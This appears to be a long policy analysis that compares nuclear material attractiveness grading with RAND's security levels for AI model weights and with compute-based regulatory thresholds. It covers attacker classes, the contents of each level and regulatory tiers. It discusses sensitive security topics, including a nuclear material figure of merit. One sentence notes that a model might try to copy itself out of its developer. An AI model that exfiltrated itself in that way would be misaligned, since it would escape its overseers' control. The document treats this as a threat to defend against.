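In 2009 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners for permission to add attractiveness to the civilian categories. Borchardt gave them two options, to keep the existing categories or to grade by attractiveness as well, because the only other possibility was to treat all the material equally.

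Mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, was one of the main materials affected. A finished assembly weighs 500 to 600 kg, and only a small part of that is plutonium. The staff expected MOX fuel to move from Category I to Category II or III, which would have made it much easier to ship. No commercial carrier in the United States could transport Category I material, so DOE's secure fleet carried all of it.

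The proposal would also have tightened some rules by requiring large amounts of americium and neptunium, two other elements usable in weapons, to be protected like highly enriched uranium. DOE already applies its uranium-235 thresholds to both elements once they are separated from other material.

The commissioners approved part of the plan in July 2010. They let the staff develop the new categories but refused to include americium and neptunium (Vietti-Cook, 2010, *Staff Requirements*). They moved reprocessing plants and the transport of MOX fuel into a separate study, with low priority until someone had substantive plans to reprocess fuel in the United States.

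Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the staff's paper in 2012 through a freedom of information request. In *UCS FOIA Finally Uncovers the NRC Staff's Plan for Weakening Fissile Material* (2012), he objected that the staff had not shown that the supposedly unattractive materials were as harmless as it claimed. The NRC had commissioned Los Alamos to study the question, but the results were not due for another two years. Lyman also feared that other countries with plutonium fuel programmes would conclude that MOX fuel did not need the strongest protection. He supported the rules for americium and neptunium, which the commissioners had rejected.

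The staff published a fuller version in 2015. It introduced a dilution factor, the weight of fissile material divided by the total weight of everything a thief could not separate from it by simple mechanical means. A solid was "moderately dilute" if this factor was at least 1% but less than 10% (for plutonium and uranium-233) or 20% (for uranium-235).

According to Horowitz, Category I amounts of moderately dilute material would have needed roughly Category II protection. A site with undiluted Category I material would have had to prevent its removal and keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times (eight, according to another part of the staff's document). A site with moderately dilute material would have had to detect a theft at once and delay the thieves until the local police could recover the material. It would still have needed armed guards, but with no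 minimum number.

The staff was stricter about radiation. It proposed treating material as self-protecting only above 50 gray per hour at one metre, fifty times the existing threshold. A 2005 study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that even 100 gray per hour would take about 30 minutes to incapacitate someone.

None of this became a rule. *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (Harris and Rivers, 2016) reported that the NRC was drafting a rule to protect equivalent material equally at every type of facility. In 2018 the commissioners asked instead for a quick, narrow rule to write the security orders issued after September 2001 into the regulations. In 2019 the staff advised them to drop the rulemaking, and in 2021 the commissioners asked for a full range of options. *Status Update on SECY Option Paper for Enhanced Security* (Reed, 2023) reported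 that the staff were still working on those options, which included attractiveness.

The NRC was still using the old categories in September 2025. In June 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many detailed requirements with performance standards, and the summary of the proposal's major provisions does not mention attractiveness.

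The question has become more practical since 2010, because some companies designing advanced reactors may want to reprocess fuel on site. Their plants would probably hold Category I quantities. The NRC has no licensing framework for such plants; it stopped working on one in 2021 for lack of industry interest. Horowitz, writing at Sandia for DOE, recommends building on the 2015 proposal. A plant whose product stays below 10% plutonium and 20% uranium-235 by weight might qualify for the lighter protection. He leaves open how these rules would combine with protection against sabotage, such as an attacker scattering the material at the plant.

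### The Los Alamos figure of merit

Charles Bathke and colleagues at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories have tried to express attractiveness as a single number. Bathke (2014), in *Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important*, gives the formula for this figure of merit (FOM):

FOM = 1 − log₁₀ [ M/800 + Mh/4500 + (M/50) × (D/500)^(1/log₁₀ 2) ]

- M is the bare critical mass of the metal in kilograms. A large M makes a device bulky and hard to move.
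- h is the heat that the metal gives off, in watts per kilogram, so Mh is the heat from one critical mass. Too much heat makes a device unstable and shortens the time for which it will keep.
- D is the radiation dose rate at one metre, in rads per hour (100 rads make one gray). It applies to the particular object a thief would take or, if there is no particular object, to a piece weighing a fifth of M. A high dose rate makes the material dangerous to steal and work with.

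Each term in the brackets measures an obstacle, and a tenfold increase in their sum lowers the score by one. The exponent on the dose rate is about 3.3, so doubling the dose rate multiplies the last term by ten. Radiation therefore has almost no effect on the score until it becomes intense, after which its term quickly outweighs the others.

A score above 2 means that a material is preferable for a nuclear explosive, and a score between 1 and 2 means that it is attractive. Between 0 and 1 it is unattractive, though it may still be usable. The published values for two materials give these results:

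| | Weapons-grade plutonium | Uranium enriched to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bare critical mass, M | 10.5 kg | 771.8 kg |
| Heat from one critical mass, Mh | 23.5 W | 0.0145 W |
| Dose rate, D | 0.00578 rad per hour | 0.0000121 rad per hour |
| M/800 | 0.0131 | 0.9648 |
| Mh/4500 | 0.0052 | 0.000003 |
| Dose term | Negligible | Negligible |
| Sum | 0.0183 | 0.9648 |
| FOM | 2.74 | 1.02 |

Bathke gives 2.73 and 1.01, and the small differences presumably come from rounding.

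The uranium score is almost exactly at the boundary of 1, but this probably isn't independent support for the 20% enrichment line. The researchers appear to have chosen the constants to match limits that already existed. The constant 800 is close to the critical mass of uranium enriched to 20%. The constant 4,500 is close to the 4,390 watts from a critical mass of plutonium that is 80% plutonium-238, the point at which the IAEA exempts plutonium. That mixture also scores 1.01.

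The formula is more informative about materials away from those limits. Plutonium from ordinary power reactor fuel scores 2.13, close to the 2.18 for uranium enriched to 93%. This supports the IAEA's choice to put nearly all plutonium in the same row of its table, whatever its grade.

The figure of merit omits several things that matter to a bomb-maker. It depends only on the kind of material, so a gram and a tonne get the same score. It also assumes that the material is already metal, so it doesn't distinguish an oxide from an ingot, whereas DOE's levels do. Bathke also lists processing time, the weight of the stolen item and the rate of stray neutrons as factors, but the formula has no separate term for any of them. Stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, and a critical mass of reactor-grade plutonium emits about ten times as many of them as a critical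 mass of weapons-grade plutonium. That would matter to a government that wanted reliable weapons, but perhaps much less to a terrorist group satisfied with any nuclear explosion.

The formula also has no term for the thief's skill, so analysts have to allow for it when they choose which material to score. For a technically advanced state they use the purified metal, and for a terrorist group they may use the metal with its impurities. A stolen alloy of reactor-grade plutonium and uranium, for example, scores below 1 if it is at least 80% uranium and the thieves cannot separate the two metals. If they can, analysts use the score for the plutonium alone, about 2.1.

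Much of the dispute over MOX fuel and reprocessing plants stems from this difference. Bathke concluded that every reprocessing product the laboratories had examined needed the highest level of physical protection. Material that met Horowitz's limit of 10% plutonium would be of little use to thieves without a chemical plant, and Bathke's calculations agree. But Bathke would also guard against thieves who can do the chemistry. The lighter rules would be adequate against them only if the police could recover the material before the thieves finished separating the plutonium, so the case for those rules depends at least as much on the speed of the police as on the dilution.

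### DOE's 2026 order

DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or Order 470.7, replaced the 2023 order and seven others in August 2026. Its stated aim is to allocate security money and staff according to the risk to each mission, rather than by "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods".

The new order leaves the graded table unchanged, including its five levels, its thresholds and its factors for converting level C into level B, so 3 kg of plutonium still goes from Category I to Category IV as it becomes more dilute.

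DOE has changed how it decides the protection for each category. Each site now sets much of its own protection, including barriers, entry searches and storage, in a plan that a designated federal official must approve. The same official approves how often the site counts its material. Under the 2023 order, sites with Category I or II material had to test their guards, alarms and accounting together at least once every 12 months. DOE now leaves performance testing to contracts and site plans.

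Sites under NNSA, which runs the weapons laboratories, still start from the design basis threat. Other DOE sites describe the attacker themselves, using threat findings the federal official has approved, and set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Contractors cannot accept a security risk on the government's behalf.

The order also affects categories indirectly through roll-up, which a site must consider if the attackers it plans for could gather smaller amounts of material in one place and complete their task. The federal official decides which arrangements of material need this analysis and how rigorous it should be, and may consult a committee of specialists first. Two sites with identical stores could therefore have different requirements because they expect different attackers. This makes sites harder to compare, though it may be a sensible use of guards. The order's effect will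 be gradual because requirements already in contractors' contracts stay in force until DOE formally changes them.

Grading other kinds of objects will probably require a similar judgement about usefulness. Mass and enrichment are unusually easy to measure, yet DOE still had to judge what a thief could do with the material. It made this judgement easier to check by tying most levels to physical form and concentration, and its 2023 order named an official to settle disagreements about a material's level. But a table of material properties cannot show how capable the thief will be, which can determine whether diluted plutonium is worth stealing.

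## The five security levels for protecting weights

DOE's attractiveness levels depend on the material, regardless of who might steal it, whereas the security levels for model weights are based on who might steal them. These security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security.

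RAND defined five classes of attacker and listed the ways someone might steal weights. It then asked experts which attackers could use which methods, and compiled a set of protective measures for each class.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls a class of attacker an operational capacity, or OC. It defines each class by the approximate upper limit of what an operation in that class can draw on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their 2026 report on know-how and reprint the definitions.

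| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
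| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

OC3 includes both criminal gangs and employees acting alone. An employee has far less money and skill than a gang, but already has access to the building and the systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

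The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, grouped into nine categories. They range from malicious software and stolen passwords to physical intrusion, tampering by suppliers, and bribery or extortion of staff. RAND included a vector if there was a known real case, if most experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

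The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND describes the published scores as a rough consensus because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Only eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

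RAND used the scores to help decide where each defence belongs. For example, if a method scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it first appears at the fourth security level. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly so that one failed defence would not expose the weights.

### What each level requires

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that a system at that level would probably need at a minimum. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it.

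- SL1 consists of ordinary good practice. The company requires a second proof of identity at login, updates its software fairly often and gives staff no more access than they need.
- At SL2, the weights stay on servers and never on laptops. The company logs every sensitive interaction with them, keeps track of all copies and has outsiders review its security. This level does not cover insiders.
- SL3 does cover insiders. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. An elite outside team attacks the system to find its weaknesses.
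- SL4 relies on hardware for critical protection because the attacker may know of many unpublished software flaws. Devices limit how fast data can leave, and confidential computing shields the weights from the rest of the machine while a chip is using them. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its staff.
- At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers.

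The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. RAND therefore considers the whole range of attacks at every level.

SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and RAND thought that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the missing technology is still a research priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth, both of which RAND had called for two years earlier.

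### A scale of protection without a scale of hazard

The 2024 report does not specify which models need which level. Its conclusion states that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". RAND limited the report to models whose weights were already judged critical to secure, and described assessing large-scale risk from models as a nascent field.

Others must therefore decide which security level a model's capabilities require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their protections to the government, with stricter rules as systems become more capable. It cites SL1 to SL5 as an example of how to define such rules. Some developers have also published their own pairings of capabilities and security levels.

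The nearest nuclear equivalent is the design basis threat, which also sets a security standard by describing an attacker. But a government chooses that attacker and requires operators to plan for it, while RAND describes five attackers and leaves the choice to the reader.

The two also differ in how well anyone can test them. A nuclear site can stage a mock assault with roughly the number of attackers in its threat description, but nobody can rehearse an operation that employs 1,000 people for several years. The closest substitute may be a proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who was also lead author on the 2024 report. Under it, US intelligence and military cyber agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. That would test many of the methods an OC5 attacker might use, but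 not its ability to sustain an operation for years.

RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to avoid detection. Weights are much harder to protect if the company's own government might seize them. The design basis threat rarely needs to cover this case, since the government that writes it normally wants the site's defences to hold.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

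The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds instructions for a particular use. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. This first version is far from complete because it deals only with measures that take years to prepare.

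The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only tested and cryptographically signed code.

A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if every other defence fails. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte would take 11.6 days to get out at one megabyte per second, and a little over three years at 10 kilobytes per second.

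But 10 kilobytes is fewer than 2,000 words of English text, and a company running thousands of copies of a model as researchers could easily need more than that every second. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure, but suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. Limiting output works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs.

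The draft would also make it hard to train a model across several sites. Enclaves would not be allowed to connect to each other by network, so large transfers would have to be made on encrypted disks. The task force acknowledges that this may rule out distributed training altogether, and has asked for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough.

A model on this network could not serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they mainly consider a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold. That case is the closest the draft comes to a hazard tier, but the developer still decides which of its models are "covered" and therefore need the protection.

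### The parallel levels for know-how

Limiting outgoing data does little to protect a secret that can be stated in one sentence, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques behind AI models. They use the same five attackers and list 44 attack vectors. Most of these come from the 2024 report, and six are new, including former employees, people looking over a researcher's shoulder and casual conversations designed to draw out information.

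Such techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power a rival needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. A thief could use a stolen method in several generations of models, but would still need the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

The main defence is to divide the know-how so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, this means informally telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may live on site.

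The insight levels supplement the weight levels. A developer might keep its weights at SL4 and its know-how at ISL2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights. "Level 4 security" would then describe only the weights.

### Building for a model that does not exist yet

The higher levels require measures that a company cannot put in place quickly. Shielded buildings take years to plan and construct. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, and Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory. Vetting enough staff is also slow, and private employers may lack the legal power to do it thoroughly.

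A developer therefore has to predict which tier its future models will be in, since it can measure a model's capabilities only once the model at least partly exists. Nuclear operators rarely face this problem. A plant designed to enrich uranium to 5% does not unexpectedly produce weapons-grade uranium, so its owner knows in advance what security it needs.

Predicting too high a tier is expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which would be largely wasted if the models needed only SL3. Predicting too low a tier may be worse, because the developer would train a dangerous model with weak security, and a thief could copy it before anyone learned how dangerous it was.

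Nevo proposes developing the capacity for high security without committing to use it. Governments and companies would develop the tools and test them in small pilot facilities. These facilities could run models but not train them from scratch, and in an emergency could house a model that proved dangerous after training. The Task Force has started similar work. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the Task Force's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with leading developers.

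This reduces the harm from a wrong prediction, but an emergency site protects a model only once it has been moved there. It would be safer to protect each training run at the level needed for the most capable model it could plausibly produce.

RAND normally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next. But it advises companies that must move up several levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures early. The developers that most need SL5 are probably in that position.

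### How far the levels can be trusted

The link between a benchmark and the attacker it should stop is based on expert judgement. The published scores show which attacks would work against a company with SL1 protection, but not how often an OC4 attacker would defeat a company that had everything on the SL4 list.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. Opinions depended partly on professional background. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most people with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential.

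RAND checked the judgements against the public record where it could, and rejected any claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attacker known to have used it. It reasonably did not rely on that record alone, because most major state operations never become public. For the same reason, outsiders have little evidence with which to check the top of the scale.

Some of the people shaping recommendations on protecting weights have a commercial interest in them. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 report, co-founded a company now called Irregular, which tests security for AI developers. Gekker and colleagues, including Lahav, disclose that several of their recommendations could expand that company's market. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

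The steps between levels are large. A company that can stop a $10 million operation but not a $1 billion one is at SL4, whether the smallest operation that would defeat it costs $20 million or $900 million. RAND presents the classes as points on a continuum and expects readers to adapt them to the threats they face. That works for a security team making its own plans, but a regulator who wrote "SL4" into a rule would be accepting companies anywhere in that range.

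The definitions also describe single operations, whereas a valuable target may face many. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The weights could therefore well be stolen within a few years even if the defence stops 95% of attacks, a rate that seems high enough to "likely thwart" any single one.

### The cost to research

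High security slows down the people who work with the models. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code would have to pass testing and be signed first. This would also affect safety research, since studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to its weights.

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that compartmentalising information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She considered official security clearances too slow for the industry, and noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. Moving engineers to remote sites next to the data centres would be hard because few want to go.

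The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better software could ease the conflict by letting many people use a model without being able to copy it. The SL5 draft similarly allows quick experiments in the outer network while keeping strict rules for the enclaves.

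None of these works estimates the size of the slowdown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its cost generally agreed that it was both needed and costly. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular organisation, which is difficult to settle without an estimate of either.

A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't, and it would suffer only part of the harm if someone stole its model. Nevo argues that companies will therefore invest too little unless the government helps or requires them to act. He adds that having the tools ready does not in itself slow anyone down. That is true of developing the tools, but a company would face delays once it started using them.

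### Attackers with AI

RAND defined its attackers in terms of human effort, and AI can now do some of that work. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed to a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that someone had found with OpenAI's o3 model. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in particular, and expects defenders to adopt the new tools more slowly than attackers because defenders have to test and approve them first.

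The definitions already cover some of this change. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is comparable to ten experienced professionals with $1 million, so one person whose AI agents can do the same work is also an OC3 attacker. SL3 still means protection against that class, but many more people may now belong to it. A company that chose SL2 because no criminal syndicate was interested in its models might have to reconsider.

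The benchmarks are more likely to go out of date. The feasibility scores describe attackers as they were in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. If AI gives OC3 attackers a method that once needed a state's resources, the defence against it should move from SL4 to SL3. A company that met only the old SL3 benchmarks would then fall below SL3.

Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defences against states to help, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat.

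## Training compute as the measure that sets the tier

The five security levels describe how well a developer guards its weights, but not which models need which level. The simplest published schemes set the level by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Of everything a regulator could measure about a model, this is the most like a mass in kilograms. It is a single number, and developers know it roughly before training starts, which is useful because they have to start on the strongest protection before there is a model to test.

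### Estimating the number

For many language models, the estimate needs only two figures:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction. It does about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

A developer can also start from its hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

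Both formulas are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. In one example, the Commission takes the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip to be 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 50,000 of these chips would take about 56 days to perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

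Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's compute before it begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the legal threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%.

The result is less reliable than a weight measured on a scale. The first formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters are counted, about 18 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it gives if only those used for each token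 are counted.

A regulator must also decide which operations count. The Commission does not count safety tests, or failed experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its generated data, without making the model any less capable.

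Outsiders can rarely check a developer's calculation of training compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and urges companies to return to that practice. Without such details, a regulator has to trust the developer's figure or estimate it from the chips used and the training time.

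### RAND's three tiers

The closest published counterpart to the nuclear table comes from RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which sketches a possible US law called SAFE-AI. The law would grade developers by the training compute of their models. A government-appointed board would set the thresholds, so the figures here are illustrative.

| Tier | Training compute | Security duties |
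|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | A security plan that meets both fixed controls and outcome standards, to defend against states; regular audits, staged attacks by government testers, continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | A security plan that meets the fixed controls; yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Below 10²³ FLOP | Registration of models; the fixed controls, with the developer certifying its own compliance |

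The fixed controls are a list of required measures, while an outcome standard might be to prevent skilled state attackers from accessing the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the fixed controls could roughly match SL3 and the outcome standards would aim for SL3 and SL4.

All three tiers include the fixed controls, so Tiers 2 and 3 would have much the same protection and differ mainly in how much the developer has to prove. Tier 3 has no lower limit, so if those controls really matched SL3, even a very small model would need defences against a criminal group with $1 million. Nuclear material below Category III, by contrast, needs only prudent management. The researchers presumably did not mean to include every small model, since they intended the law for a select group of developers.

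Three models show how the thresholds work. The first two are invented, and the third is GPT-3.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 |
| 1.75 × 10¹¹ (GPT-3) | 3 × 10¹¹ | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 |

The second model took more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and nearly a third as much as the first model. The same duties nevertheless apply to it as to GPT-3, whose theft would hardly matter today because anyone can download better models for free. Tier 2 spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, so a model's placement in it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Category II for plutonium spans only a factor of four, from 500 g to 2 kg.

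The board could divide Tier 2, but it would have little basis for choosing where. The nuclear thresholds are at least loosely related to the critical mass of each material, but nobody has found an amount of compute at which models suddenly become dangerous. Narrower tiers would also make an error in the compute estimate more likely to put a model in the wrong tier. With a 30% margin of error, the first model's true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10²⁶ to 1.56 × 10²⁶, so it might belong in either Tier 1 or Tier 2.

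### The US export rule of January 2025

The US government briefly made training compute a legal test for protecting model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of export-controlled goods and technology. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

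Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and the bureau would normally have refused one. But companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive the weights without a licence, and keep them in most countries, if they had specific security measures against diversion. The bureau gave companies until January 2026 to put these measures in place, eight months after the deadline for most of the rule. It placed no new limits on selling access to a model over the internet, because its concern was where the weights were stored.

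The bureau called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance because, for a given architecture, more compute generally produces a better model. It promised to consider better measures as they became available. It chose 10²⁶ partly because government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make it considerably easier to threaten national security. It also argued that controls on models trained with less compute would not work, because such models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers.

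The bureau exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that are no better than a free download. This reasoning does not apply to nuclear material. States guard their plutonium just as closely when other states have some, since a thief would still gain plutonium by stealing it. The bureau compared models using an average of common benchmarks, so the rule already depended partly on test results. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen above 10²⁶.

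Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it later.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists other laws and drafts, from the EU, the US government and several US states, that base duties on compute or development cost. The US think tank CSIS reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that American bills often set a high training threshold.

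### The EU's threshold

The AI Act's main threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's developer must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Commission's guidelines do not specify which security level counts as "adequate".

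The first two of the three example models are above the EU threshold. The second model's developer would therefore have had extra duties in Europe, while the US rule would have let it export the weights freely. GPT-3 is above only the lower figure of 10²³, which the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models.

A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should not be classified as high-risk. Safeguards are not grounds for escaping the classification, however safe they make the model. Wilkey and Crawford applied the same principle to nuclear material when they held that a better vault does not make plutonium less attractive. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as high-risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

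The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Bertuzzi had already criticised the threshold in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), writing that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

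Tens of models cannot all be among the most advanced, so the EU's compute threshold no longer matches its definition. If the aim is to identify the leading models, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute.

### What compute leaves out

If the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold should instead fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the first example model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is in Tier 2. In just under seven years, 10²³ FLOP would be enough. Dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend as general language performance,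 but a fixed threshold would probably miss more models with those abilities each year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that developers of closed models were using secret methods to get more capability from the same compute than developers of open models. A thief could therefore gain considerably more from one model than from another trained with the same compute.

Training after the main run can also change a model a great deal at little cost. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, to train DeepSeek-V3 further. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of its reinforcement learning work at $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the reported cost of training the original model, so the extra compute would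 add little to the total.

Rules about modified models have the same weakness. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the London law firm Slaughter and May. The work on DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen far below that threshold.

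Users can improve results further without any training. When DeepSeek had the same model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to about 87%, with no change in the weights or their training compute. What a thief can do with stolen weights therefore depends partly on how many chips the thief has, which no measure of the training run can reflect.

Distillation is probably the hardest case. It means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires some of the larger one's abilities. A distilled DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters scored about 55% on the same competition, far more than the original DeepSeek-V3.

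The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger parent model. Suppose the first example model, with its 10¹² parameters, generates 10¹² tokens of private data to train a model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the small model adds 1.8 × 10²³. The total is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 1/55 of the parent's training compute and well below the EU threshold.

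A competitor can also distil a model without permission by collecting its answers. Strong protection for the original model's weights does not stop this, since the competitor does not need access to them. IFP, a US think tank, wants several federal agencies to help companies prevent such distillation.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also misses small specialised models. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help people without expertise to make weapons. Such a model could be dangerous even if it were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, partly addressed this by requiring companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data above 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for most other models.

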